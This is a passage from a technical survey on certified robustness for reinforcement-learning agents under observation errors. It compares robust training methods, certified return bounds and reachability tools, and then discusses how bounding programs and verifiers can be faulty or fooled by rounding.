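SA-DQN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss. For a state s, let a* be the action with the highest Q-value there, and let x stand for any state in the box around s. The penalty is

max{ highest value of Q(x, a) − Q(x, a*), −c },

where the highest value is over all x in the box and all actions a other than a*. The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the box. In training, the box surrounds the true state, which a simulator knows. For the centre of the worked network's square, the exact penalty is 1.5, because a2 leads by that much at s1 = s2 = 1. Fast-Lin puts it at 2.25 and IBP at 3, so the loss penalises the looseness of the bound along with the real weakness.

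Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler method, attacking the agent during training, was mostly ineffective. On BankHeist, an agent attacked on half its training frames scored 9 when tested under attack, while SA-DQN scored 1,232.

RADIAL penalises overlap between the actions' Q-value intervals. If a is the action taken and y is another action, let D(y) be the lead of a over y at the true state, or zero if a is not ahead. The penalty is the sum, over all other actions y, of

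D(y)·max{ 0, Q_up(y) − Q_low(a) + D(y)/2 }.

The factor D(y) gives the overlap little weight when the two actions are almost equally good, since confusing them would do little harm. The last term adds a margin of half the current lead. In the worked network, a1 leads by 1, and IBP gives Q_up = 2.5 for a2 and Q_low = −1 for a1, so the penalty is 2.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4. With the simplified formula for a1, the penalty falls to 2. In most of their Atari experiments, Oikarinen and colleagues weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 0.2.

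SA-DQN's penalty compares two actions at the same state, so it doesn't directly train the network to tighten each action's own Q_low. RADIAL's intervals seem closer to what the worst-case rule needs, but they cover only part of each Q-value. The Atari networks split each Q-value into a value for the state, which all actions share, and an advantage for each action. Oikarinen and colleagues bound only the advantages and take the shared value at the true state. This is enough to show that the ranking of the actions can't change. But a valid Q_low must also allow the shared value to vary over the box, and RADIAL's loss does nothing to tighten the bounds on that value.

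### Training the values themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a loss that suits the worst-case rule better on paper. With T as the usual Q-learning target, the loss is

max{ (T − Q_low(a))², (T − Q_up(a))² } + the sum over y ≠ a of max{ (Q(y) − Q_low(y))², (Q(y) − Q_up(y))² }.

The first part of the loss pulls both bounds for the action taken towards its target. The second pulls the bounds for every other action towards that action's own Q-value. In tests with the nominal rule, this loss did worse than the overlap penalty on all four games. On RoadRunner it scored 4,240 under attack, compared with 44,445 for the overlap penalty. We can't infer from those tests how it would perform with the worst-case rule, which depends on tight bounds for every action.

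CAR-DQN, the method in the 2025 paper, uses only the action taken. Its loss for one recorded step is the worst error anywhere in the box:

highest value of |T − Q(x, a)| over all x in the box around s.

With IBP, this error is at most the larger of |T − Q_low(a)| and |T − Q_up(a)|. For a1 in the worked network and a target of 3, IBP gives a bound of 4, while the exact error is 2. CAR-DQN then averages over a batch of steps, weighting each in proportion to exp(error/λ), so the steps with the largest errors count most.

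The paper derives this loss from a theorem showing that even when a Q-network's average error is tiny, almost every state can have another state close by where the network picks a wrong action. Keeping the largest error small prevents this. In the experiments, however, most of the benefit seems to come from searching the box rather than from the weights. On RoadRunner, the agent scored 48,230 under attack with λ = 1 and 36,760 when every step had equal weight. Ordinary Q-learning, which does not search the box, scored 0.

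CAR-DQN's loss also pushes the Q-values to be constant within each box. Training can't fully achieve this in a task where values vary, because neighbouring boxes overlap. But the more nearly constant they are, the closer Q_low is to the Q-value at the observed state, and the less often the worst-case rule will choose a different action from the nominal rule.

WocaR, which mixes a worst-case value with the ordinary one, looks further ahead. Q_low allows for one misleading observation now, whereas an attacker can mislead the agent again at every later step. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to the value of a fixed policy under its strongest attacker. For an agent that follows the nominal rule, their update amounts to

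W(s, a) ← r + γ·(lowest W(s', a') over the actions a' that some observation near s' could make the agent choose),

averaged over chance events, where s' is the next true state. Bounds on the Q-values help here, because the agent can never choose an action whose Q_up is below another action's Q_low. WocaR's Q-learning version estimates a worst-case value of this kind, combines it with the ordinary target, and adds a penalty that discourages changes of action. It does not need to train an attacker.

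### How the methods compare

The 2025 paper tested all four methods on the same games. Each method started from the same ordinary network and trained it for another 4.5 million steps with an epsilon of 1/255. The table shows results for RoadRunner, the hardest of the four games. Scores are averages over 50 episodes, and the attack is a ten-step gradient method.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 5/255 | Certified actions | Training time |
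|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 3,074 | 81.9% | 27 h |
| RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 23,248 | 99.4% | 12 h |
| WocaR | 43,686 | 45,636 | 6,538 | 95.6% | 20 h |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 15,592 | 76.0% | 14 h |

CAR-DQN scored highest at the epsilon used in training, while RADIAL was the most robust to stronger attacks and had the most certified actions. In the other three games, all four methods kept nearly their full score under an attack of 1/255, and at least 89 percent of their actions were certified.

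The certified rates should be read with caution. The same paper gives CAR-DQN 94.7 percent on RoadRunner in a separate comparison. For SA-DQN on that game, Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5 percent in 2020, and Oikarinen and colleagues reported 60.2 percent. Given this spread, the older figures are best treated as historical background, and small differences in this column mean little.

Scores under attack can also overstate an agent's robustness, because these attacks are designed only to change its preferred action. Oikarinen and colleagues propose a harsher test that finds every action the bounds can't rule out at each step and makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under the gradient attack but 0 in this test, while RADIAL scored above 44,000 in both. The score of 0 may understate SA-DQN's robustness, since loose bounds fail to rule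 out some actions that no real attack could cause.

On RADIAL's RoadRunner network, the nominal rule and the exact worst-case rule would agree on about 99 percent of frames, since they always agree where the nominal action is certified. Certified training of this kind makes the worst-case rule largely unnecessary.

### What the training costs

In the Atari tests, the loss in ordinary performance was small. SA-DQN's score fell by about 6 percent on BankHeist and 12 percent on Freeway, and the other methods mostly lost less. Every method beat the ordinary network on RoadRunner, but each had also trained for 4.5 million more steps, so this isn't good evidence that robust training improves play.

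However, an epsilon of one grey level is very small, and training for it can reduce accuracy far more on harder tasks. When Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier with 1,000 image classes for the same epsilon, its error rate on unaltered images rose from 49 to 84 percent. For control tasks with larger sensor errors, the loss in performance could be anywhere between these cases.

A network can also satisfy a robustness penalty by hardly responding to its input, so choosing a network by its certified rate alone can lead to the wrong choice. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised RADIAL's margin from half the lead to three quarters, the BankHeist agent scored 896 both without an attack and at every attack strength. With the smaller margin, it had scored about 1,350. On Freeway, their loss on the values themselves produced an agent whose actions were all certified but whose score stayed at 21.75,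 while an ordinary agent scores about 34.

Distorted Q-values are a more serious problem for an agent that ranks its actions by Q_low. Korkmaz has found that robustly trained networks give inaccurate values for non-optimal actions, and SA-DQN's penalty shows one way this can happen. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the penalty pushes the network toward a gap of 1 between the two highest Q-values, even if those actions are really worth 10 and 9.8. The network can reach that gap only by raising the first value, lowering the second, or both.

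They support this with a measurement on one episode of Freeway, in which SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values and RADIAL had smaller errors. The evidence is weak, and it comes from the developers of a competing method. The measurement also compares each prediction with the reward that followed, so it doesn't test the Q-values of actions the agent did not take.

Errors in the Q-values of those other actions don't affect the nominal rule's choice as long as the best action still has the highest Q-value, but they can change the worst-case rule's choice, because the safest action is often not the one with the highest Q-value at the observed state. If training lowered a2's Q-value in the worked network by 0.6 everywhere to keep it below a1's, a2's worst case would appear to be 0.9 instead of 1.5. The agent would then take a1, whose worst case is 1. The bounds would be sound for the new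 network, and the suboptimality certificate would not reveal the error.

A designer who plans to use the worst-case rule should therefore compare the trained network's Q-values with measured returns for every action, including those the agent would normally avoid. This is simple in a simulator, where the designer can reset to the same state before each trial, force a different action once, then let the agent continue as usual.

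### Applications in radio and robotics

In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) train Q-networks to keep a radio link working while three jammers interfere. The receiver measures the jamming power on five channels, with an error of up to 10 watts for each jammer. Separate networks choose the channel, the transmission power and the type of signal. Each network has three hidden layers of 32 units, so IBP takes little compute and its bounds loosen over only a few layers.

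Their loss is the ordinary loss plus an equally weighted sum of Q_up(other) − Q_low(best) over every action whose interval overlaps the best action's. In their simulations, the agent's performance stayed completely stable within the assumed error, though it was slightly worse than with perfect sensing.

One step of the method weakens the guarantee. Before comparing the intervals, the network squeezes each one towards its centre c with the function

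g(Q) = c + (Q − c)·exp(−0.005·|Q − c|).

An interval that reaches 100 on either side of its centre shrinks to about 61 on either side. Two such intervals with centres 150 apart overlap before squeezing but not after it. The original Q-values could still change order, so the separation shows that the ranking of actions is stable only if the agent ranks them by the squeezed values and uses the same centres whatever it observes. The squeezing function stops rising at a distance of 200 from the centre, so if an interval extends further than that, squeezing its two ends no longer gives limits on the values between them. The stable results in simulation are therefore better evidence for the method than the intervals are.

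Large image networks have too many layers for any quickly computed bound to stay tight. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study robot arms whose camera may have shifted slightly. A large image encoder turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and a small policy network turns that list into a sequence of movements. They freeze the encoder, measure how far camera shifts move its output, and compute bounds only for the policy network.

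The bounds use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Because later layers keep these numbers, errors from the same source can cancel, as they do in backward substitution. Each unstable ReLU adds one new vector for its relaxation error. For a1 in the worked network, the zonotope gives a range of 0 to 4, the same as Fast-Lin.

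The training loss is

imitation loss + λ·max{ 0, average width − target width },

where the width measures the largest possible change in any movement command, relative to the size of the whole command. The weight λ rises while the average width is above the target and falls when it is below, so the designer chooses a width instead of guessing a weight. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced the effect of camera shifts on the robot's actions without making it worse at its tasks. Training on the demonstrations alone, training for consistency between camera views, and training against individual attacks all left larger deviations.

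Huang and colleagues use the enclosures mainly to shape the training. They set the size of the input set to cover the encoder's shift in 95 percent of held-out states, so some camera positions fall outside it. To get the limit they report to users, they run the trained policy on sampled camera positions and apply conformal prediction to the measured deviations. This limit is never looser than the one they get by calibrating the enclosures on the same samples, but it holds only with a chosen probability and only for camera shifts like those sampled.

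## What a bound on Q-values says about actual returns

Q_low bounds only the network's output, however tight training makes the bound. In the worked network, a Q_low of 1.5 for a2 means that the network outputs at least 1.5 for a2 at every state in the box, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will earn that much. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL's guarantee covers only the network's approximate Q-value at each step and not the true reward. The network's estimates may be wrong, and even the true Q-values assume that the sensors will work perfectly in the future. A true Q-value is also an average over chance events, so the return of a single episode can be lower.

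### When the network is wrong

Write Q_true(s, a) for the return the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible with perfect sensors. Q-learning tries to estimate this quantity. Suppose the estimate is off by at most alpha for every action and every state in the input set. Then

Q_true(s, chosen) ≥ Q_low(chosen) − alpha.

The suboptimality certificate weakens by twice as much, because the network may underestimate the best action and overestimate the chosen one:

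Q_true(s, top) − Q_true(s, chosen) ≤ certificate + 2·alpha.

With an error alpha of 0.3, the guaranteed value of a2 falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and its certificate of 1.5 rises to 2.1. An alpha above 0.25 could also change which action is safer, because the exact worst cases of a1 and a2 are 0.5 apart.

Alpha is rarely known. Training measures how far each Q-value is from its target, but the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state. If this gap, averaged over chance events, were at most δ for every state and action, alpha would be at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 allows an alpha of 1. The training loss doesn't guarantee even this bound, because it averages over recorded steps and a few states can have much larger gaps.

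Comparing Q-values with measured returns in a simulator shows the error at the states tested. It doesn't bound the error at states between those, because true values can change abruptly. For example, a robot that would have stopped in time can collide if it brakes a few centimetres later.

Choosing the highest value also favours actions that the network overestimates. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the network's error for each is independently +alpha or −alpha with equal probability. The agent then picks an overestimated action three times out of four.

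### Pessimism about scarce data

Offline reinforcement learning also uses deliberately low values, but to compensate for scarce data. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and cannot try actions to correct its mistakes. If the record contains few examples of an action, the network may greatly overestimate that action's value. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the data become scarcer. If the penalty is 2/√n for an action recorded n times, it is 0.2 with 100 examples and 1 with four.

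The offline penalty applies even if the agent knows its state exactly, and more data would reduce it. Q_low is below the Q-value at the observed state because the agent doesn't know its exact state. A better sensor would raise Q_low, but more data wouldn't remove this gap. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning also deals with uncertainty about the state, although its name is similar to those of offline methods.

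A designer can combine the two by training a network with the offline penalty and then computing Q_low over the input set. If the penalised network never overestimates the true value inside the set, the designer doesn't need to subtract alpha from Q_low. The suboptimality certificate would still need a limit on how far the network underestimates the other actions, and the penalty makes those errors larger.

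### A correct bound and a lower return

Even if the network makes no errors, its Q-values are the expected returns for an agent that sees the true state and takes the best action from the next step on. The real agent instead receives another inaccurate observation and applies the worst-case rule again.

For example, a robot must decide whether to enter a corridor. A barrier at the far end has a gap either 0.5 m to the left of the centre or 0.5 m to the right. Going through the gap is worth 10, turning back at the barrier 2, hitting the barrier 0, and staying out of the corridor 5. There is no discounting. The sensors locate the gap to within 0.5 m, so if they place it exactly in the centre, it could be on either side.

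| Step | Action | Q-value, gap on left | Q-value, gap on right | Q_low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Stay out | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Go left | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Go right | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Turn back | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Entering is worth 10 on either side because a robot with perfect sensors would find the gap. This robot enters, gets the same central reading at the barrier, and turns back. It earns 2, although Q_low for entering was 10 and staying out would have earned 5. Every number in the table is correct for a robot with perfect sensors. Worst-case Bellman training tries to learn values like the 2 that this robot actually earns by entering.

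In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) likewise point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long episode.

### Adding up the certificates

The suboptimality certificates do limit how much return the agent loses, if we add them up. Call the loss at step t the difference in Q_true between the best action and the chosen one at the true state. A standard identity in reinforcement learning then gives

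expected return = V − E[ loss(0) + γ·loss(1) + γ²·loss(2) + … ],

where V is the expected return of the best agent with perfect sensors from the same starting state. In the corridor, the losses are 0 for entering and 8 for turning back, so the return is 10 − 0 − 8 = 2.

Each loss is at most that step's certificate plus 2·alpha if the input set contains the true state. The discounted sum of these limits therefore bounds the expected shortfall, even under repeated attack. But when the robot enters the corridor, it has only its first certificate, which is 0. It gets the second, which is 8, when it reaches the barrier.

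To guarantee a return in advance, the designer would need a limit C on the certificate at every state the agent might visit. The shortfall is then at most (C + 2·alpha)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and C = 0.1, this bound is 10 if the network is perfect and 20 if alpha is 0.05.

Alpha doesn't matter in one case, when the agent can certify at every step that no observation error changes its nominal action. It then behaves exactly as it would with perfect sensors and earns the same return. Kumar and colleagues point out that this argument fails if even one step can't be certified. They and others therefore certify the total reward directly.

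### Using random noise to certify returns

If the errors are ordinary sensor noise, the designer can measure the return directly. For example, if each episode's return is between 0 and 200 points, then after 10,000 independent test episodes with realistic noise, the designer can be 99 percent confident that the true average is at most about 3 points below the measured one. This method works for any agent, including one that uses CARRL, and does not involve Q-values. However, it does not cover errors chosen by an attacker.

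Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, extends such measurements to attackers. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before choosing an action, both in training and in use. The attacker can adapt to everything that has happened so far, but the L2 size of all its changes over the whole episode is at most B. If the agent reaches a certain return with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches that return under attack with a probability of at least

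Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For instance, a success rate of 95 percent stays at or above 74 percent when B = σ, and at or above 36 percent when B = 2σ. The added noise makes attacked and normal observations hard to tell apart, so an attack can only partly change what the agent does.

The proof of a similar result for classifiers does not apply directly, because an attacker who reacts to earlier noise can make the combined noise over the episode non-Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on a single component of the first observation. They also constructed an environment and a policy for which the formula is exact, so a better guarantee requires knowing something about the task.

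To bound the average return with 95 percent confidence, they run 10,000 episodes, estimate the probability of exceeding each possible score, and apply the formula to each estimate. In CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps, the certified averages were higher than the scores of undefended agents under an actual attack. In the full game of Pong, the certificates did not scale with the game's length.

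The L2 budget is the main obstacle to using this method with the box-shaped input sets of earlier sections. If each of CartPole's four inputs can be off by 0.075 at each of 200 steps, the total L2 error can reach 0.075·√800, or about 2.1. With a σ of 0.2, B/σ is more than 10, and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Increasing σ would help, but the agent would have to balance the pole with much noisier observations.

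### A limit at every step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the L2 error at each step to ε instead of setting a total budget. Over H steps, the total can reach ε√H. One of their bounds concerns percentiles of the return. To bound the p-th percentile under attack, they take a lower percentile of the returns without an attack, at

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With H = 100 steps and ε = σ/10, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. This bound comes from the policy-smoothing formula with B = ε√H, so by Kumar and colleagues' proof it also holds against attackers who adapt.

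Their bound on the average return is much looser because it depends only on σ and the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, not on how the returns are distributed. In the same example, it subtracts about 80 percent of that difference.

A third bound comes from searching possible trajectories:

1. At each state, average the Q-values over random noise, as *CAMP in the Odyssey* does, to work out which actions an error of up to ε could make the agent take.
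2. Follow each of those actions in the environment and repeat the calculation at the next state.
3. Take the lowest total reward among all the trajectories.

The search works only if the environment is deterministic, since otherwise one action could lead to many next states. The number of trajectories can also grow quickly, reaching up to about a million if two actions are possible at each of 20 steps. For some agents, the bound equalled the score under a real attack over a wide range of ε, so it was exact there. But in Pong the search gave a useful bound only for small errors and little added noise.

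Wu and colleagues included CARRL among the nine methods they tested, although they consider it suitable only for low-dimensional environments. An agent that combines CARRL with added noise needs a larger input set, because the noise moves the observation further from the true state.

### Making better use of the measured returns

Policy smoothing applies its formula to each score threshold separately. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, instead bounds the average return in a single optimisation. Its method, ReCePS, first bounds how far an attack can shift the probability distribution of episodes, then finds the lowest average return that any distribution within that bound could have. The dual of this problem has only two variables, so a standard convex solver can handle it.

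Under an L1 budget, where the attacker's changes add up to at most ε, the probability of any event can change by at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, or 38 percentage points when ε = σ. Suppose an agent scores 200 in 90 percent of episodes and 50, the lowest possible score, in the rest, for an average of 185. In the worst case, 38 percent of all episodes drop from 200 to 50, which lowers the average to about 128.

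Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to set the two variables and another 10,000 to compute a bound with 99 percent confidence. For L2 errors, their bounds were tighter than those from policy smoothing, most clearly in the Atari game Freeway, but the advantage shrank as σ increased. ReCePS can also limit the number of actions that an attacker changes if the agent sometimes takes a different action at random.

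*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, extends ReCePS to agents that care about more than the average. It certifies

(1/β)·log E[ exp(β·return) ], with β below zero.

When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variance more heavily. If an agent earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average is 5, but the risk-averse value with β = −0.2 is about 2.8.

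The paper assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. With Gaussian noise and an L2 budget, this assumption loses no generality, because Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case is an attacker who uses the whole budget on the first observation. The same is true of an L1 budget, since the L2 norm of a change is never greater than its L1 norm.

The main experimental result is that moderate risk aversion in training raised the certified bounds, even those on the ordinary average. In a simulated moon landing, the bounds improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A machine-maintenance task suggests why. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, at a cost of 2, so it is less likely to miss a necessary repair because of a wrong reading and risk a breakdown, which costs 5. But an agent that is too cautious wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

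### Following the errors through a learned model

The smoothing methods treat the environment as a black box. CAROL, the method in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, learns a model of how states change and passes intervals through it. As in CARRL, the observation error at every step lies in a box. The paper's example is a one-dimensional agent that starts at 1 and may misread its state by up to 0.5. Its action equals its observation, and both its reward and its next state equal the current state plus the action. The next state also includes random noise with mean zero, which we omit here.

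1. The agent observes a value between 0.5 and 1.5 and takes an action in the same range.
2. The first reward and the next state are therefore both between 1.5 and 2.5.
3. The second observation, and so the second action, is between 1 and 3.
4. The second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5.

The total is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without errors. An attacker can force the total down to exactly 4 by lowering both observations by 0.5. Unlike a bound on a Q-value, this calculation includes the second error and the agent's actual response to it. If the agent chose among discrete actions, as CARRL does, the calculation would have to follow every action that the errors could trigger.

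The intervals widen from step to step for the same reason they widen from layer to layer in IBP. CAROL's experiments used simulated robots with continuous actions. The robots were trained for errors of 0.05 or 0.075, but the certificates covered errors of only 1/255, at least 12 times smaller. Even so, CAROL no longer gave good bounds when the horizon reached 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and 20 steps for HalfCheetah. Full episodes of these tasks usually last 1,000 steps.

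CAROL also replaces one unknown error with another. It doesn't need alpha, but it needs a limit on the model's error, and that limit holds only with probability 1 − δ at each step. The paper's theorem subtracts

(1 − (1 − δ)^T)·C

from the computed reward over T steps, where C is a constant from the proof. The experiments used a δ of 0.1, which makes the deduction 65 percent of C after 10 steps and 88 percent after 20. The certified rewards in the paper's charts do not include it. They are useful for comparing training methods, but the guarantee for the real environment is weaker than the charts suggest.

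### Closed-loop reachability

If the designer knows the equations of motion, there is no model error. A verifier can then join the controller's network to those equations, repeat the pair once for each time step, and bound the chain as if it were one deep network. Engineers call this closed-loop reachability because each action affects the next state, which the controller uses to choose its next action.

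The simplest version draws a box around the possible states after each step and starts the next step from that box. But the box includes states that the system cannot reach, and the excess grows with each step. If each step rotates a square by 45 degrees, for instance, the box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is still the same size. A tighter version writes the later states as linear functions of the starting state, as backward substitution does for the layers of a network, so errors from different steps can cancel.

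Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine this approach with branch and bound. Their verifier, CLIPPER, bounds the nonlinear equations of motion above and below with linear functions, so it can use the same kind of bounds as CROWN. When a bound is too loose, it splits either a unit in the controller or the set of possible states at some time step. Splitting at intermediate steps as well, rather than only at the start, reduced the volume of the final sets by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 for the same number of pieces.

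The verifier checks whether the system always reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states, not how much reward it earns. That check would be enough for a task like Everett and colleagues' pedestrian simulation, where reaching the goal without a collision earns the full reward of 1. The verifier would also need a description of every way the pedestrian might move.

CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 benchmark problems, more than any other tool in the comparison. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and computed the reachable states for the four problems whose specifications are false. It failed on the other two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking. Horizons ranged from 10 to 50 steps. A cruise-control problem with 50 steps took half a second, and a navigation problem with 30 steps took more than 14 minutes.

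These controllers receive the true state, and the uncertainty comes from the starting position and disturbances to the motion. To include sensor errors, a designer would add a new uncertain input to the controller at every step. To verify CARRL itself, the chain would also need to include the calculation of every Q_low and the choice of the highest one.

| Method | What it needs from the environment | Errors it covers | How far ahead it reaches |
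|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing and ReCePS | Sample episodes | A total L2 budget, or L1 for ReCePS | Whole episodes, if the total error stays small |
| CROP, percentiles | Sample episodes | L2 at each step | Whole episodes, but looser as √H grows |
| CROP, search | Deterministic behaviour | L2 at each step | Until there are too many trajectories |
| CAROL | A learned model and a limit on its error | A box at each step | Under 10 or 20 steps on the harder robots |
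| CLIPPER | Known equations of motion | Starting state and disturbances | Up to 50 steps in the tests |

None of these methods yet covers a CARRL agent with a realistic box of sensor errors over hundreds of steps. A designer who needs a long-term guarantee can sometimes get it from another controller. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts with a slow fallback controller proven to always reach the goal and stay there. At each step, the wrapper uses a learned value estimate to choose between the fallback and a faster learned policy. It keeps the fallback's guarantee of reaching the goal even if the value estimate is inaccurate, but it does not prevent collisions on the way. The analysis also assumes that the controllers receive the true state, so sensor errors would need a separate proof.

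## Checking that a computed bound is sound

So far we have assumed that the program computing Q_low implements the mathematics correctly. A bug in that program often produces no error message. The agent gets a plausible number that is too high and may choose a worse action because of it.

### Testing a bound against the network

Every state in the input set provides a test, because the network's Q-value there can't be below Q_low. A designer can run these checks on observations recorded from real episodes:

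1. Set every epsilon to zero. Q_low and Q_up should both equal the deployed network's output, apart from rounding.
2. Restore epsilon and run the network at many random states in the input set, and at each action's worst corner.
3. From several random starts, follow the gradient towards lower Q-values without leaving the input set.
4. Compare the lowest value found with Q_low. If it is below Q_low, the bound is wrong. Otherwise, the gap between them is the most by which Q_low can fall short of Q_min.
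5. Search upwards in the same way to test Q_up, and compare the inputs of the hidden ReLUs with their limits l and u.
6. Repeat the comparison on small networks, using an exact solver instead of a search.

In the worked network with an epsilon of 1, Fast-Lin's Q_low for a1 is 0 and a search finds a Q-value of 1 at s1 = 1. The bound is therefore at most 1 too low.

Step 3 needs random starts because a gradient search from the observed state, s1 = s2 = 0, would never move and would return 3. Both ReLUs receive exactly zero at that point, and PyTorch treats the slope of a ReLU as zero there. The same happens from any start in the left-hand quarter of the square, where both ReLUs are off. Five random starts all land in that quarter about once in a thousand tries.

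Exact bounds also can't get worse when the input set shrinks. If an exact solver or IBP breaks this rule, the program has a bug. But CROWN can break it even when implemented correctly, because its lower lines switch slope. In the earlier example with limits of 0.2 for s1 and 1 for s2, extending the range of s1 down to −0.201 raises the lower bound for a2 from 1.45 to about 1.70, although the new box contains the old one.

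### Common faults and how they show

One easy mistake is to use the ReLU's lower line for a negative weight, where Fast-Lin should use the upper line. The program's formula for a1 then becomes 3 − s1, and Q_low rises from 0 to 2, above the exact worst case of 1. The zero-epsilon test misses the mistake because no ReLU is unstable when epsilon is zero. A search exposes the mistake as soon as the search reaches the right-hand edge of the square.

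Another fault is to reuse the limits on ReLU inputs from an earlier observation. Suppose the previous reading was s1 = −3, where both ReLUs are off throughout the box. If the program keeps those limits for the reading s1 = 0, it gives a1 a Q_low of 3. If the previous reading was s1 = 3 instead, the program treats both ReLUs as always on and computes lower bounds of 1 and 1.5. These happen to be exact, so no search for low Q-values would reveal the fault, but step 5 would, because the ReLU inputs fall outside their supposed limits. ACT, a verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, similarly compares sampled runs with computed bounds. Another useful check is to bound one observation, then a different one, then the first again, since the first and third results should be identical.

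Sometimes the bounds are correct for the network given to the verifier but not for the deployed one. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which exporting a network to a verifier can change it, including different padding and missing preprocessing. If the exported network lacks the normalisation step, the zero-epsilon test will usually show a mismatch, but only if the designer compares the bounds with the output of the deployed program rather than that of the exported copy.

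The zero-epsilon test can miss mistakes in the size of the input box. With frame stacking, an Atari agent receives its last four images together, so if each image can contain errors, all four need a non-zero epsilon. A program that varies only the newest image still passes the test. So does one with epsilon in the wrong units, because zero is the same in every unit. For example, if preprocessing divides a position by 0.2 and the program doesn't divide epsilon too, the box is five times too narrow. A search inside the box won't reveal these mistakes either. To catch them, the designer should disturb the raw readings by their full limits, pass them through the deployed preprocessing, and check that every result falls inside the box.

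### When a search finds nothing

A search can miss the one state that would expose a fault. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test verifiers on errors that are hard to find by search. They trained 26 small classifiers to give wrong answers at chosen points, by a margin of about 0.01, while training them against attacks elsewhere in the box. They kept 206 planted errors that strong attacks couldn't find, even with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. A verifier that reports any of these cases as proved has a fault.

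When splitting on ReLUs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all ten hidden errors in two networks with average-pooling layers. Both tools relied on auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed this, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share a library. A 2023 version of Marabou also reported proofs for 19 of 20 hidden errors in two Transformer networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but did not find the cause.

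Kaulen and colleagues included such cases in the 2025 verification competition. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of thirteen tools, including one for the winner.

### Rounding errors

A program can be free of these faults and still give a false bound, because the proofs behind the bounds assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose one layer adds 100 million to an input x and the next subtracts 100 million. If x is between 3 and 4, a proof over real numbers gives a lower bound of 3. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the sum rounds to 100 million and the network outputs 0.

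Ordinary training rarely produces such constants, but someone who controls the weights can insert them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier formally proved correct for real arithmetic. It bounds how fast a classifier's outputs can change and multiplies that bound by the size of the L2 input error. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for errors between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the error sizes normally used for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none for any test image.

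He then added 1 million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. A search found 24 of those certificates to be false. On CIFAR-10, a similar change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9 percent of those issued. Rounding is therefore a small concern for a network the designer trained, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

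*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests several leading verifiers on networks with hidden backdoors and finds that, although sound in theory, they also fail to bound the deployed versions correctly. Jia and Rinard had already concluded, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that a verifier must allow for rounding in both the network and its own calculations.

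Rounding can also break IBP's assumption that each activation function never decreases as its input increases. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), meets this assumption in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign gives 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at 15.000003. If a unit's input interval contains 15 and ends at 15.000003, IBP's upper limit is slightly too low.

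### Outward rounding and safety margins

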